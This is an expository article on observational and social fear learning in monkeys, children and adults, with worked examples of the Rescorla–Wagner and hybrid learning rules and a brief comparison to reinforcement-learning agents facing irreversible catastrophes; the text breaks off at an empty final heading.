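# Observational and social fear learning as a route to avoiding first-hand catastrophe

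## What it means to learn a danger from someone else's harm

In observational fear learning, an animal or a person comes to fear something after watching another individual suffer harm, or show fear, in its presence. Psychologists have studied it in experiments since at least the 1960s, and monkeys, people and mice all do it. It is a form of social learning, biologists' term for any learning that an individual does from others or in interaction with them. It lets the observer learn about a danger from an injury that only the other individual, called the demonstrator, suffers. It is less clear how much of what an injury teaches the demonstrator can pass to the observer.

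Trial and error works well when mistakes do little harm. A young fox that misses a rabbit goes hungry for a while, then tries again and gets better at hunting, but a young rabbit that misjudges a fox is killed and cannot try again. *Social learning through associative processes*, a paper on computer models of how animals learn from one another, uses this comparison to explain why learning about lethal things leaves so little room for mistakes. The comparison is also a reason to expect genes to contribute more to recognising predators than to recognising food.

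In 1995 Boyd and Richerson used population-genetic models to show that social learning is adaptive when information is difficult or dangerous to get alone, now known as the "costly information hypothesis". In 2004 Laland turned this into a rule of thumb, "copy when asocial learning is costly", where asocial learning means learning by oneself. *Co-Evolution of Social Learning and Evolutionary Preparedness in Dangerous Environments* sets out this history. Death is the extreme case, because an individual killed while learning about a danger cannot use what it learned.

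### Learning from one's own pain

Psychologists study first-hand learning mostly through direct fear conditioning, a procedure that descends from Pavlov's experiments on salivating dogs. An experimenter shows a volunteer a blue square and gives a mild shock to the wrist at about the same time. After a few pairings, the square alone sets off the kind of bodily response that the shock did. The square has become a danger cue (CS+ in the papers), the shock is the harm, and the reaction to the square alone is the learned response. Experimenters usually add a safe cue (CS−), such as a yellow square, that no shock ever follows. A person waiting for a shock may sweat at anything that appears on the screen, so only a difference between the responses to the two squares shows that the volunteer has learned something about the blue one.

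Researchers measure the response differently in different species. Rats and mice freeze, staying still and watchful, and an experimenter can time how long. In people the usual measure is the skin conductance response. Arousal causes slight sweating, as *Words as cultivators of others minds* explains, and sweat lets more current through the skin. Researchers also ask volunteers to rate how strongly they expect a shock. These methods measure behaviour, arousal and belief respectively, and their results need not agree. None of them measures the feeling of fear itself, which is one reason to prefer the term "threat learning", as Olsson, Pärnamets and colleagues (2018) do in *Social learning of threat and safety*.

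A learned fear can also fade if the blue square appears again and again with no shock. Psychologists call this extinction, and therapists use it when they expose patients to the thing they fear. But the fear sometimes comes back by itself. *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety* (Yamamori and Robinson, 2023) gives the current explanation, which is that extinction adds a new memory of safety that competes with the old memory of danger and does not always suppress it.

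Researchers cannot run direct conditioning with a harm that the volunteer might not survive. It is therefore a good model of how a person learns about wasps or hot stoves, but a poor model of how anyone comes to fear a cliff.

### Three routes to a fear

In 1977 the psychologist Stanley Rachman examined the theory that people acquire fears by conditioning and proposed three pathways. Field, Argyris and Knowles, in *Who's afraid of the big bad wolf*, list them as direct conditioning, vicarious learning, and information or instruction. A child who fears dogs because one bit her learned the fear first-hand. If a child fears dogs because he saw one bite his brother, or saw his mother go rigid whenever a dog came near, that is observational fear learning. A child who has only heard that dogs bite has an instructed fear, which is acquired from words alone.

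The brother's bite is evidence that the dog does harm, while the mother's stiffness is evidence only that she expects harm, and she may be wrong. Researchers count both as observational fear learning, and *Watch and Learn*, a review of how children learn about threats, defines the term to include both.

All three routes have a laboratory version, and the blue square can serve as the cue in each. In the instructed version, which *Prefrontal cortex, amygdala, and threat processing* describes, the experimenter tells the volunteer that a blue square predicts a shock and then shows the square. In the observational version, the volunteer watches a film of a demonstrator going through the conditioning procedure, then meets the same cues in person. *Observational threat learning influences costly avoidance behaviour in healthy humans* stresses that the observer never suffers the harm, so a stronger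 response to the danger cue than to the safe one has to come from the film. The routes can also combine when people hear accounts of what somebody else saw, and *Learning via instructions about observations* compares this kind of learning with watching directly.

The share of human fears acquired by each route is uncertain. According to *Watch and Learn*, most early experiences of learning about threats are vicarious. *Learning fears by observing others* (2007) makes a more cautious claim, that first-hand experience "may not be how most fears are acquired in humans". As Field and colleagues point out, the early evidence for the indirect routes was retrospective. It depended on people's memories of how a childhood fear began, and a bite is probably easier to remember than a mother's tense reaction. Experiments can show that a route works, but not how often people acquire fears that way.

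### The arithmetic of a surprise

What does a single harm teach? The best-known answer is a rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, by far the most influential of the early models of its kind according to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*. The idea is that surprise drives learning. An animal compares what happened with what it expected and corrects its expectation by part of the difference:

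V ← V + α(λ − V)

V is the strength of the link between the cue and the harm, or how strongly the learner expects harm when the cue appears. It starts at 0 for a new cue. λ (lambda) is the greatest strength that this harm can support, and by convention it is 1 on a trial with a shock and 0 on a trial without one. The difference λ − V is the prediction error. α (alpha) is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets what share of the error the learner corrects each time. *Rapid learning dynamics in individual honeybees during classical conditioning* notes that in the original theory α was the product of the cue's salience and the harm's salience. A faint cue or a weak shock therefore slows learning. The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old V.

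Take α = 0.3, the value that Yamamori and Robinson use in an illustrative simulation, and λ = 1.

| Trial | V before | Prediction error | Correction (0.3 × error) | V after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.66 |

Each shock surprises the learner less than the one before, so the learner learns less from it. After n shocks V equals 1 − 0.7ⁿ, which passes 0.95 at the ninth shock. The honeybee paper treats V as the probability that the animal responds to the cue. On that reading, a learner that has had three shocks would still ignore the cue about one time in three.

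If the harm is fatal, the learner dies on the first trial and never makes the correction to 0.30. The simplest argument for observational learning is that an observer who sees three demonstrators meet the cue and die can make all three corrections, reaching 0.66, without being hurt.

This assumes, though, that a harm seen counts for as much as a harm felt. It could count for less in two ways. If watching only slows learning, say to α = 0.15, three demonstrators bring V to 0.39 and seven bring it to 0.68, so more victims make up the difference. If watching instead lowers the ceiling, say to λ = 0.5, three demonstrators bring V to 0.33 and no number of them can bring it past 0.5. Some evidence suggests that at least the form of the rule is the same for both kinds of learning. Olsson and colleagues review an experiment in which the same people learned from their own shocks and from shocks to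 somebody else, and one error-correcting model best described their expectations in both conditions. *Resolving temporal threat uncertainty by observational learning involves the amygdala* likewise reports that learning from others about when a threat will come closely mirrors first-hand learning. Neither finding means that α and λ have the same values for an observer as for a victim.

Under this rule, when two cues appear together, the learner compares the harm with the sum of what both cues predict. Suppose a light already has a V of 0.66 and a shock now follows the light and a new tone together. The error is only 0.34, so the tone gains 0.10 instead of the 0.30 it would have gained alone. If the light had reached 1, the tone would gain nothing. Psychologists call this blocking, and experiments on animals have confirmed it. If the same holds for observers, a person who already has an explanation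 for the demonstrator's injury would learn little about any other cue present.

Rescorla (2003), in *Contemporary Study of Pavlovian Conditioning*, described his own rule as oversimplified and "demonstrably incorrect in many ways", though still serviceable. The rule cannot account for fear that returns after extinction, because it treats extinction as simply lowering V. It also fixes the learning rate, α, whereas human data usually fit better with a hybrid rule in which α rises after large errors and falls after small ones. With the settings Yamamori and Robinson use to simulate the hybrid, V would be 0.30, 0.66 and 0.85 after the first, second and third shocks. The learner speeds up after the first surprise, but the rabbit would have had to survive that surprise to benefit.

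### Agents that learn by trial and error

Computer scientists use a close relative of the same rule to train programs. At each step of reinforcement learning (RL), an agent, which may be a program in a simulation or the controller of a robot, takes an action in its current state, receives a numerical reward, and moves to a new state. Training changes the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to collect as much reward as possible over time. Yamamori and Robinson distinguish two kinds of agent. A model-free agent stores only a value for each action in each state and corrects that value by a fraction of the error, just as the blue square's V changes. A model-based agent also has a map of which actions lead where, so it can plan. Using the map takes more computation, but the agent can work out that a path ends badly without taking it, provided that the map is correct and did not come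 from its own harmful experiences.

A catastrophe is an outcome so harmful or so permanent that the learner must never experience it, even once. A trap is a state that an agent can enter but never leave, so one wrong action loses it all later reward. A robot that rolls off the top of a staircase and breaks has suffered a catastrophe and entered a trap. In a simulator, the programmer can restart the run, so the agent can fall ten thousand times. Outside the simulator the robot, like the rabbit, may not survive its first mistake. Traps are both a practical and a mathematical obstacle for any agent that has to try an action to find out what it does.

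### What to ask of each case

Monkeys, volunteers, islanders and programs have little in common, so it helps to put the same three questions to all of them.

An observer does not feel the shock and has to learn from a substitute signal, such as a scream or a grimace. Psychologists treat this signal as a "social" harm in its own right, which affects the observer roughly as a shock affects the victim. In instructed fear the substitute is a sentence, and for a machine it may be a record of another program's failure. All of these carry less information than the event itself, since a grimace, for example, can show that something hurt without showing whether it could kill.

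A danger signal from someone else can teach a learner only if it already means something to the learner. *Social learning through associative processes* models this with a simulated learner that meets a predator alone half the time and beside an experienced animal the other half. The experienced animal gives a warning call half of the times it spots the predator, so the learner hears a call in at most a quarter of the encounters. The predator starts with a value of zero, and the learner comes to avoid it because the warning call has a large negative value from birth. Without that inborn value, the call would not teach the learner to avoid the predator. In people, empathy seems to give such signals some of their meaning, and a spoken warning needs a listener who knows the language.

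An observer can learn the wrong lesson when a demonstrator panics at something harmless, or when the observer attributes a real injury to the wrong cue. *Predation selection impacts social information use in guppies (Poecilia reticulata)* adds that animals which learn from others may act on outdated or irrelevant information. People can also develop strong fears of events they have only imagined, which is one drawback of being able to fear a harm without suffering it. First-hand learners make mistakes too, but a false fear from any source tends to persist because people avoid the experiences that would correct it. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, V changes only on trials, and someone who avoids the cue has none. With α = 0.3, three harmless meetings with a dog would lower V from 0.66 to about 0.23, but the V of a child who crosses the street to avoid every dog stays at 0.66.

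## Monkeys that learned to fear snakes from other monkeys

In 1980 the psychologist Susan Mineka and two colleagues tested ten wild-reared and ten laboratory-reared rhesus monkeys by placing food on the far side of a real snake or a snake-like object. Most of the wild-reared monkeys showed considerable fear of real, toy and model snakes, while most of the laboratory-reared ones reacted only mildly, according to the abstract in PsychTable's *Wariness Around Snakes*, an entry in an online catalogue of traits that may have evolved by natural selection.

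The wild-reared monkeys had spent their first years in India and had presumably learned to fear snakes there, though nobody saw it happen. Ohman and Mineka (2001) argue in *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness* that the monkeys had probably learned by watching others, because India has many deadly snakes, including cobras, and few monkeys would have survived an attack. Mineka and her colleagues tried to produce the same fear in monkeys that had never left the laboratory.

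### Eight minutes of watching

In the main test, a monkey sits in a cage facing a clear, open box. The experimenters put an object in the box and a treat on a ledge behind it, so the monkey has to reach over the object to eat. A calm monkey takes the treat within two or three seconds, and a frightened one leaves it there. The experimenters also count signs of distress, such as grimacing, clutching the cage or flattening the body against the back wall.

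In an experiment published in 1984, Mineka and colleagues had six laboratory-reared monkeys watch five wild-reared monkeys react to snakes, over six sessions of 15 trials. These figures come from a student's summary, Vaninetti's *Mineka et al. (1984) Critique* (2023), which reports that all six observers learned the fear, whereas the paper's own abstract reports that five did. An earlier experiment in the same paper found no fear of snakes in young monkeys from laboratory family groups. Growing up among monkeys that feared snakes was evidently not enough, and the young probably had to see others react fearfully to a snake.

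In 1985 Michael Cook, Mineka and others repeated the procedure with observers and demonstrators that were not related. According to Ohman and Mineka's summary of both experiments, the observers' fear was nearly as intense as that of the wild-reared demonstrators. It appeared on three measures and in two settings, and it had not weakened three months later, although the monkeys had seen no snakes in between. It made no difference whether the observer was related to the demonstrator or had met it before.

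The monkeys also learned quickly. Mineka and Cook reported in 1993 that observers had acquired a significant fear after a single session, and Ohman and Mineka reported that watching for more than eight minutes added nothing. The monkeys seem to have come close to their maximum fear in a handful of trials, which suggests a high learning rate for this cue under the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

The most fear an observer can learn seems to depend on the demonstrator. The more fear a demonstrator showed, the more distress its observer showed while watching and the more the observer later feared snakes. An observer therefore adopts something like the demonstrator's estimate of the danger, which may be too high or too low. For example, a monkey that watched a companion show mild fear of a cobra would presumably learn only a mild fear of cobras.

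In another of the 1993 experiments, some observers saw the demonstrator panic but could not see the snake. All the observers showed distress in the first session, but only those that could see the snake still did in later ones. Mineka and Cook concluded that observers soon get used to the sight of another monkey's fear. The lasting distress is probably the observer's own new fear of the snake. Learning by watching thus resembles Pavlovian conditioning, with the demonstrator's panic in place of the shock, and the observer must see a cue along with the panic to learn anything lasting.

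### The same panic with a different object

Phobias of snakes, spiders and heights are fairly common, but phobias of hammers, knives and electrical outlets are not, although most people today encounter outlets more often than snakes. In 1971 the psychologist Martin Seligman attributed this pattern to preparedness, an evolved readiness to learn some fears more easily than others. According to the theory, ancestors who quickly learned to fear snakes left more descendants. People would then need very little experience to acquire the fear, though the theory does not say they are born with it.

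If preparedness holds for observation too, a monkey that watches another panic at a snake should learn more fear than one that watches the same panic at a flower. This is hard to show with live demonstrators, because monkeys are less frightened of flowers than of snakes, and observers learn less from a weaker display. Cook and Mineka (1989) avoided this problem by using edited videotapes in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*. They filmed two demonstrators reacting to a live snake and a very large toy one, then replaced the snakes in the footage. The demonstrators appeared to panic at a toy snake on one set of tapes and at artificial flowers on the other, with identical grimaces and retreats.

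The observers were 22 laboratory-reared monkeys that had never seen a snake or a flower, real or artificial. Each watched two tapes per session for 12 sessions, spread over three to four weeks. Each tape had six one-minute scenes of the demonstrator panicking, mixed with short scenes in which it calmly reached over a wooden block for food. Each observer therefore saw 144 minutes of panic, 18 times as much as a monkey needed to learn to fear snakes from a live demonstrator. The observers seemed to react to the tapes as if they were real. Some reached for the treat on the screen, and some backed away and looked away when the demonstrator panicked.

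Before watching the tapes, both groups reached quickly over the toy snakes or flowers. Afterwards, the monkeys that had watched other monkeys panic at toy snakes took far longer to reach over a toy snake than over a block and showed more distress. The monkeys that had watched the same panic directed at flowers still reached over flowers as readily as over blocks. They are unlikely to have overlooked the flowers, which were much more conspicuous than the dull rubber snakes, at least to human eyes.

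Flowers and snakes differ in more than how dangerous they are, so Cook and Mineka used two toy animals in a second experiment. One group of the 20 observers saw demonstrators panic at a toy crocodile and stay calm beside a toy rabbit, and the other group saw the reverse. The first group learned to fear the crocodile. The second learned to fear neither toy, and its distress at the rabbit fell. General nervousness cannot explain the fear of the crocodile, because both groups had seen both toys and the same panic, but only the monkeys that had seen panic and crocodile together learned to fear it.

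With groups this small, the tests could have missed a weak fear of flowers or rabbits, and Cook and Mineka themselves call it problematic to accept that observers cannot learn one. But their earlier, more complicated experiment with snakes and flowers had the same result, which makes a strong fear of flowers unlikely. The last test came only two to five days after the last tape, with no three-month check like the one in the earlier studies.

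One of the two demonstrators on the tapes was a 32-year-old wild-born female. The other was a seven-year-old raised in the laboratory that had learned to fear snakes in an earlier experiment by watching another monkey. No snake had ever harmed this second demonstrator. A fear can evidently pass from one monkey to another and then to a third.

### Ruling out dull flowers

Perhaps monkeys are simply bad at learning about flowers. To exclude this, the researchers had to show what psychologists call a selective association, in which a cue goes especially well with one kind of outcome. Write L(cue, outcome) for how well an animal learns that a cue goes with an outcome. In this case a selective association requires three things:

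- L(snake, fear) > L(flower, fear)
- L(flower, food) > 0
- L(snake, food) ≤ L(flower, food)

Cook and Mineka also trained monkeys to use the same videotaped snakes and flowers as signals that food was available. The monkeys learned from the flowers about as readily as from the snakes, so they could see, remember and act on the flowers, and had difficulty only in connecting them with fear.

In another experiment, the two researchers showed observers a demonstrator panicking at a snake and flowers together, with nothing to indicate which had caused the panic. The observers became afraid of snakes but not of flowers. Outside the laboratory, an observer usually faces the same ambiguity, because a frightened animal has many objects around it. Preparedness helps the observer pick the right one, as long as the danger is evolutionarily old.

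### Why the animals had to come from a laboratory

Experiments with people had already suggested preparedness. In 1975 Ohman and colleagues paired pictures with an uncomfortable shock and then stopped the shocks. Volunteers who had received a single shock kept responding to pictures of snakes or spiders, while even five shocks did not produce a lasting response to harmless subjects such as flowers. But people grow up with stories, films and warnings about snakes, so the volunteers may already have mildly disliked them, and experimenters cannot remove the effect of that earlier exposure.

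Experimenters also cannot ethically give people a phobia, and skin conductance rises with attention and interest as well as with fear. The monkeys in Wisconsin were afraid enough to give up food. They had no history with any of the objects, so a difference in their fear of snakes and flowers is much harder to attribute to upbringing.

These experiments do not show that evolution equipped rhesus monkeys to fear snakes in particular. Cook and Mineka concede that there is little direct evidence that snakes prey on rhesus monkeys, and less that crocodiles do. They suggest testing primates that evolved without dangerous snakes, which should lack the bias if the evolutionary theory is right. They also do not know which features of a snake the monkeys respond to, though their toys were neither slimy nor fast, which counts against those two features.

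The psychologist Graham Davey raised a sharper objection in 1995. Every panic on the tapes was originally a reaction to a snake. Some monkeys, such as vervets, react in distinct ways to different predators, and if rhesus monkeys do the same, the reactions on the tapes may have meant something like "snake", which made no sense beside a flower. Ohman and Mineka reply that nobody has found such a system of signals in rhesus monkeys, and that laboratory-reared ones showed no fear of snake-like shapes such as electrical cords before training. They add that specialised signals would only strengthen the case for evolution. That last reply is a fair defence of the theory, but how much observation can teach matters more here. If Davey is right, a monkey might still learn to fear a new object from a demonstrator whose reaction suited that object, and the tapes would understate what observation can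 teach.

### Children learn from almost any frightened face

Human infants, like the laboratory monkeys, can learn to fear snakes. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Aren’t Born Afraid of Spiders and Snakes* describes a review of research on infants and toddlers, which concludes that the fear is absent at birth but learned quickly. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which children see an adult's facial expression. Askew, Dunne and colleagues (2013), in *Stimulus fear-relevance and the vicarious learning pathway to childhood fears*, describe a study by Gerull and Rapee (2002) in which toddlers of 15 to 20 months watched their mothers look frightened or disgusted at a rubber snake or spider. The toddlers then showed fear of the toy and avoided it.

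This agrees with the monkey results. But when Dubi and colleagues (2008) used the same procedure with flowers and mushrooms as well, they found no significant difference between what toddlers learned about these and about snakes and spiders. Askew and Field (2007) showed seven- to nine-year-olds pictures of unfamiliar Australian marsupials beside photographs of scared faces. The children's fear beliefs rose and were still raised a week later, and the children became more cautious about approaching a box they believed held one of these animals.

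Askew and colleagues then compared the marsupials with other things. In their first experiment, 64 children aged six to ten saw one marsupial or flower ten times with a scared face and another ten times alone. The average rating on a fear scale from 0 to 4 rose from 1.48 to 2.14 for the picture paired with the face, and from 1.42 to 1.69 for the other. Fear rose about equally for flowers and marsupials. A second experiment, with 59 children, replaced the flowers with caterpillars, because caterpillars look more like the creatures people commonly fear, and again found no difference. A third used snakes and worms. Across all three, learning was mostly similar whatever the object, and the researchers propose that children who learn from adults bypass preparedness.

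The children's fears were much milder than the monkeys'. A rise to 2.14 takes the average child from "not really" worried to roughly "don't know", and no child had to give up food. In the first experiment, the children also placed a toy figure on a board representing a nature reserve, about 42 cm from the paired picture and 21 cm from the other. But both pictures were on the board at once, so moving the figure away from one meant moving it towards the other. When the second experiment showed one picture at a time, the difference in distance shrank from 21 cm to about 4 cm.

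The children also had help from language. The experimenters told them that each face showed how the person had reacted to the animal, so the lesson was partly verbal. In Ohman's work with adults, people learned to respond to snakes and to harmless pictures at about the same speed, but the response to harmless pictures faded sooner once the shocks stopped. Askew and colleagues tested children straight after the learning, so they could have missed an advantage of this kind. Preparedness may therefore still affect how strong or how lasting a child's fear becomes. The children's results do rule out a general rule that primates learn only ancestral dangers by watching. The animal evidence is also mixed, since several non-primate species readily learn from others to avoid things that evolution gave them no reason to fear.

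### Watching a calm monkey first

Observation can also teach that something is safe. In 1986 Mineka and Cook let laboratory-reared monkeys watch a calm monkey with snakes before they watched a frightened one. The earlier experience protected them from acquiring the fear, an effect the researchers called immunization. Egliston and Rapee (2007) found a similar effect in children whose mothers had first responded positively to the object. Immunization happens before the observer has learned the fear, but in people, watching a calm demonstrator can also weaken an existing fear, which is called vicarious extinction.

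The Rescorla–Wagner rule does not predict immunization. A monkey with no fear of snakes starts with V = 0, and a calm demonstrator supplies no harm, so λ = 0 as well. The prediction error is zero, and the observer should learn nothing. When it later watches a frightened demonstrator, its fear should grow as fast as in any other monkey. Since it did not, the observers must have learned something from the calm sessions that a single number for expected harm cannot represent, perhaps a memory that snakes are safe or a habit of paying them less attention.

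This is good news for a therapist or a parent, but less welcome for an animal that depends on others to identify a lethal danger, because a snake is still venomous even if another monkey was calm around it. When a danger seldom strikes, observers have many chances to see others come to no harm. By the time somebody panics or dies, the observers may already have learned to discount the evidence.

### Old dangers and new ones

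The monkeys that ignored other monkeys' panic at flowers were right, because the flowers were harmless, but they had no way of knowing that. The observers would presumably have reached over the flowers just as readily if the flowers had been poisonous to touch. A bias that protects an animal from false alarms about unfamiliar things also makes it ignore true ones.

The evidence on how far this applies to people is mixed. In a 1981 experiment with direct shocks, adults' responses to pictures of electrical outlets faded sooner than their responses to snakes and spiders, even though outlets can give shocks. A 1989 experiment found that pictures of a gun pointing at the viewer, followed by a loud noise, conditioned fear about as well as pictures of snakes followed by a shock. Ohman and Mineka think the guns mostly made volunteers more reactive from the start, but they accept that a strong enough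 culture of danger, or a severe enough trauma, can make fear of a modern object as strong as fear of an ancient one. Together with the children's results, this suggests that people can learn a new danger from others but may need more repetition to keep the fear.

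## People who watched a stranger receive shocks

Adults who watch a stranger receive shocks after a blue square appears will sweat when the square later appears on their own screen. Laboratory monkeys did not learn to fear flowers by watching other monkeys panic, yet a blue square is no more an ancestral danger than a flower. Because adults can say what they expect and lie still in a brain scanner, psychologists have used them to study how closely learning from someone else's pain resembles learning from one's own.

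### A film, then the same squares

The standard experiment has two phases. *Endogenous opioids regulate social threat learning in humans* (Haaker, Yi and colleagues, 2017) uses a version in which the volunteer first watches a film of a demonstrator sitting at a computer with an electrode on one wrist. Blue and yellow squares appear on the demonstrator's screen for nine seconds at a time, 24 times each. One color is the danger cue. On half of its appearances, the demonstrator gets a shock after 6.5 seconds, winces and twists the arm. The other color is the safe cue, and the demonstrator sits calmly while it is on screen.

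In the second phase the squares appear on the volunteer's own screen, 12 times each, with no demonstrator. The volunteers wear electrodes too, and the researchers have warned them that a shock could come at any time, but none does. In the 33 volunteers with usable readings, the danger cue produced more sweating than the safe cue. If the film had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about three times in a hundred (p = 0.029). The method probably understates what people learned, because each square shown without a shock also teaches the volunteer that it is safe.

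For *Learning fears by observing others*, Olsson, Nearing and Phelps (2007) scanned adults during such an experiment using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow as an indirect sign of neural activity. They were mainly interested in the amygdala, a small structure deep in each temporal lobe that first-hand fear conditioning seems to require. A patient known as SP, whose amygdala was damaged on both sides, never sweated at a blue square that preceded shocks, yet could explain that the square predicted them.

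The observers' amygdalas responded while they watched the demonstrator and again when they faced the cues themselves. *Learning fear by watching*, Dobbs and Ochsner's commentary on the study, points out that activity in the amygdala, the insula (a fold of cortex that responds to pain, among other things) and the medial prefrontal cortex also predicted how well each person learned. People use the medial prefrontal cortex when they work out what somebody else is thinking or feeling, so the observers may have been interpreting the demonstrator's behaviour as well as linking a colour with a shock.

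The researchers had also told the observers that they would take part in a similar experiment, according to Live Science's *Brain Can Learn Fear By Seeing Others’ Fears*. The study therefore mixed observation with instruction. The film showed the observers which colour to worry about, and the researchers told them that the worry applied to them. Someone who sees a dog bite a stranger has to infer, without being told, that the dog would bite other people too. The study's suggestion that observed fears "may be as powerful as" first-hand ones therefore holds, at most, for observers who already expect the same treatment.

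### Pain that comes without warning

A newer pair of experiments gives some idea of what the film can do without the threat. In *Resolving temporal threat uncertainty by observational learning involves the amygdala*, published in September 2026, Simon Knobloch and colleagues showed volunteers films of what they described as a precise but painful new way to measure blood pressure. The cuff on the patient's arm concealed a heating device. A screen in the film displayed three horizontal bars, each with a coloured stretch, and in every trial a slider took 24 seconds to travel along one of them. On the first bar, the patient felt pain as the slider crossed the coloured stretch. On the second, the pain could come at any point, and on the third it never came. Nobody told the volunteers about this pattern.

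Afterwards the volunteers watched the sliders without the patient and rated how strongly they expected pain, from −100 (certain of none) to 100 (certain of pain). In the first experiment, the 20 volunteers wore no device and knew they would feel no pain, so they rated what they would expect if they were attached to it. Their expectations still followed the film. Between the start of a trial and the coloured stretch, the average rating rose by 117 points on the predictable bar, 91 on the unpredictable one and 48 on the harmless one. A film can evidently teach people which signals go with harm even when they are in no danger. But these ratings measure a belief about a hypothetical situation, which may involve no fear.

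In the second experiment, 23 people lay in a scanner wearing a cuff like the patient's, after being warned that it might cause some discomfort. Their ratings climbed less than in the first experiment, by 83 points on the predictable bar, 55 on the unpredictable bar and 24 on the harmless one. The researchers conclude that people can learn from others when a threat will strike as well as what signals it. There is good evidence that people learned to tell the painful bars from the harmless one. The evidence about timing is weaker, because these volunteers had also rated the bars before they saw any film. The climb on the predictable bar exceeded the climb on the unpredictable one by 24 points before the film and 28 points after it. The earlier gap was not statistically significant, but it was almost as large as the later one, so little of the later gap can be attributed to the film. The first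 experiment had no ratings from before the film, and its difference between the two painful bars just missed significance.

After the film, the volunteers in the scanner expected more pain at the start of an unpredictable trial than at the start of a predictable one, which is better evidence that people learned about timing. An observer who sees harm strike without warning, as it does in many real disasters, has no cue to watch for and can learn only that the whole situation is dangerous.

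The scans showed a similar contrast. The amygdala's response to the predictive cue weakened as the film went on, as would be expected if viewers had less and less to learn from the cue, while part of the amygdala stayed active throughout the unpredictable trials. The researchers had hoped to confirm the ratings with skin conductance, but only 13 people gave usable readings.

### One network with two ways in

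In *A common neural network differentially mediates direct and social fear learning* (2018), Lindström, Haaker and Olsson compared learning from a felt shock with learning from a seen one in the same experiment. The two kinds of learning had indistinguishable effects on behaviour and involved the same network, centred on the amygdala, the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC). Finding no difference in behaviour is weaker evidence than showing that the effects are equal. Laboratory shocks are also mild, and a strong or injurious one might well teach the victim much more than it teaches someone watching.

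The researchers also used dynamic causal modelling to estimate how signals travelled through the network. They proposed several circuits that differed in where a signal entered and which connections it followed, calculated the scanner readings each would produce, and compared these with the real readings. In the best-fitting circuits, the signal entered through the amygdala during first-hand learning and through the anterior insula during learning from others. This makes sense if a shock to one's own wrist is unpleasant from the start, whereas the brain has to turn the sight of a stranger's wince into something unpleasant before it can learn from it. But the method can only choose among the circuits that the researchers propose, and it does not directly trace a signal from one region to the next.

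Beyond the entry point the two kinds of learning looked alike. In both, the anterior insula controlled a signal called associability, which passed to the ACC. Associability is the changing α of the hybrid rule, a learning rate that rises with surprise. A common version of the rule updates it after every trial:

α ← η|λ − V| + (1 − η)α

The new rate is a mixture of the old rate and the size of the latest surprise, |λ − V|, with η (eta) setting how much the latest surprise counts. Suppose η and the starting value of α are both 0.3, which reproduces the values of V that Yamamori and Robinson's settings gave. An observer sees three shocks, then a trial with no shock, then another shock.

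| Trial | Outcome | α on this trial | Prediction error | V after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shock | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 2 | Shock | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 3 | Shock | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| 4 | No shock | 0.50 | −0.85 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Shock | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

By the fourth trial the shocks have become less surprising and α has begun to fall. The missing shock on that trial is a large surprise, so α rises to 0.61 and the observer learns faster from the next shock than from any earlier one.

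The same rule partly explains immunization, which a fixed α cannot explain. Immunization is the protection that monkeys got from first watching a calm demonstrator, and adults show a similar effect. *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* (Albert, Benke and Melzig, 2026) reports Golkar and Olsson's finding that people who first saw a demonstrator meet two cues without any shock did not later acquire a fear by observation. When α can change, each calm trial multiplies it by 0.7, so five of them reduce it from 0.30 to 0.05. The first frightening trial then raises V to only 0.05. But that trial is surprising enough to raise α again, and V would reach 0.37 on the next one. So the rule predicts that calm demonstrators delay fear by about one trial, which is less protection than the monkeys and adults got.

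None of these scans shows that learning from others requires the amygdala, the insula or the ACC. A region can be active because it produces the learning or because it responds to activity elsewhere in the brain. Dobbs and Ochsner add that scans cannot show what a person is feeling. Someone who watches a beating may be angry while the victim is afraid, although similar regions are active in both. Haaker and colleagues likewise note that overlapping activity in pain does not have to mean a shared mechanism. To show that a region is necessary, researchers need to see what happens without it. *Prefrontal cortex, amygdala, and threat processing* describes such evidence from patients with brain damage, but for instructed fear. The best evidence for learning by watching comes from mice, and *Social learning in humans and other animals* reports that disrupting their ACC impairs this learning.

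### Blocking the body's own painkillers

Haaker and colleagues came closer to an intervention in people by using a drug. The brain makes its own opioids, which dull pain much as morphine does. During first-hand conditioning, it releases them in the amygdala and the periaqueductal grey (PAG), a region deep in the midbrain, where they weaken the signal a shock produces, so the animal learns less from it. If a drug blocks the opioid receptors, the signal stays strong and the animal ends up more afraid of the cue.

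The researchers wanted to know whether this also happens when somebody else gets the shock. They gave 22 healthy men 50 mg of naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors, and gave another 21 a vitamin pill. Neither the men nor the researchers knew who had received which. About 90 minutes later the men watched the film in a scanner and took the first test. They took another three days later, when the drug was out of their systems.

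In the men who had taken the vitamin, the PAG's response to the demonstrator's shocks shrank during the film, as a prediction error does when the learner comes to expect the shock. In the naltrexone group, the PAG's response did not shrink, and the amygdala responded more strongly to the demonstrator's shocks than it did in the vitamin group. The brain's own opioids therefore appear to weaken what people learn from watching someone else in pain.

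The evidence that the drug made the men more afraid is weaker. The groups did not differ in the test straight after the film. Three days later, the naltrexone group showed a bigger gap in sweating between the danger cue and the safe one, but the usual test of that difference gave p = 0.061, just above the conventional limit of 0.05. A one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, gave p = 0.030. Amygdala activity during the film predicted a man's fear three days later in the naltrexone group (a correlation of 0.65) but not in the vitamin group (−0.06). The researchers also acknowledge that the drug may have stopped the men from getting used to the shocks or from losing their fear during the first test, rather than strengthening what they learned.

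*The Role of Mu-Opioids for Reward and Threat Processing in Humans*, a review, considers these results alongside two drug studies of first-hand learning and concludes that the brain's opioids dampen both kinds of learning. Not every experiment supports this. In *Naltrexone during pain conditioning*, Pontén, Fust and colleagues (2020) gave 30 people the same dose or an inert pill, then taught them that one picture went with strong pressure and another with weak pressure. The volunteers later rated a medium pressure as more painful when it followed the first picture, and naltrexone made no significant difference. That study measured pain, not fear, so both results could be right. But it suggests that any effect of naltrexone on how people learn about cues is modest or hard to detect in groups this small.

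### What passes from one person to the other

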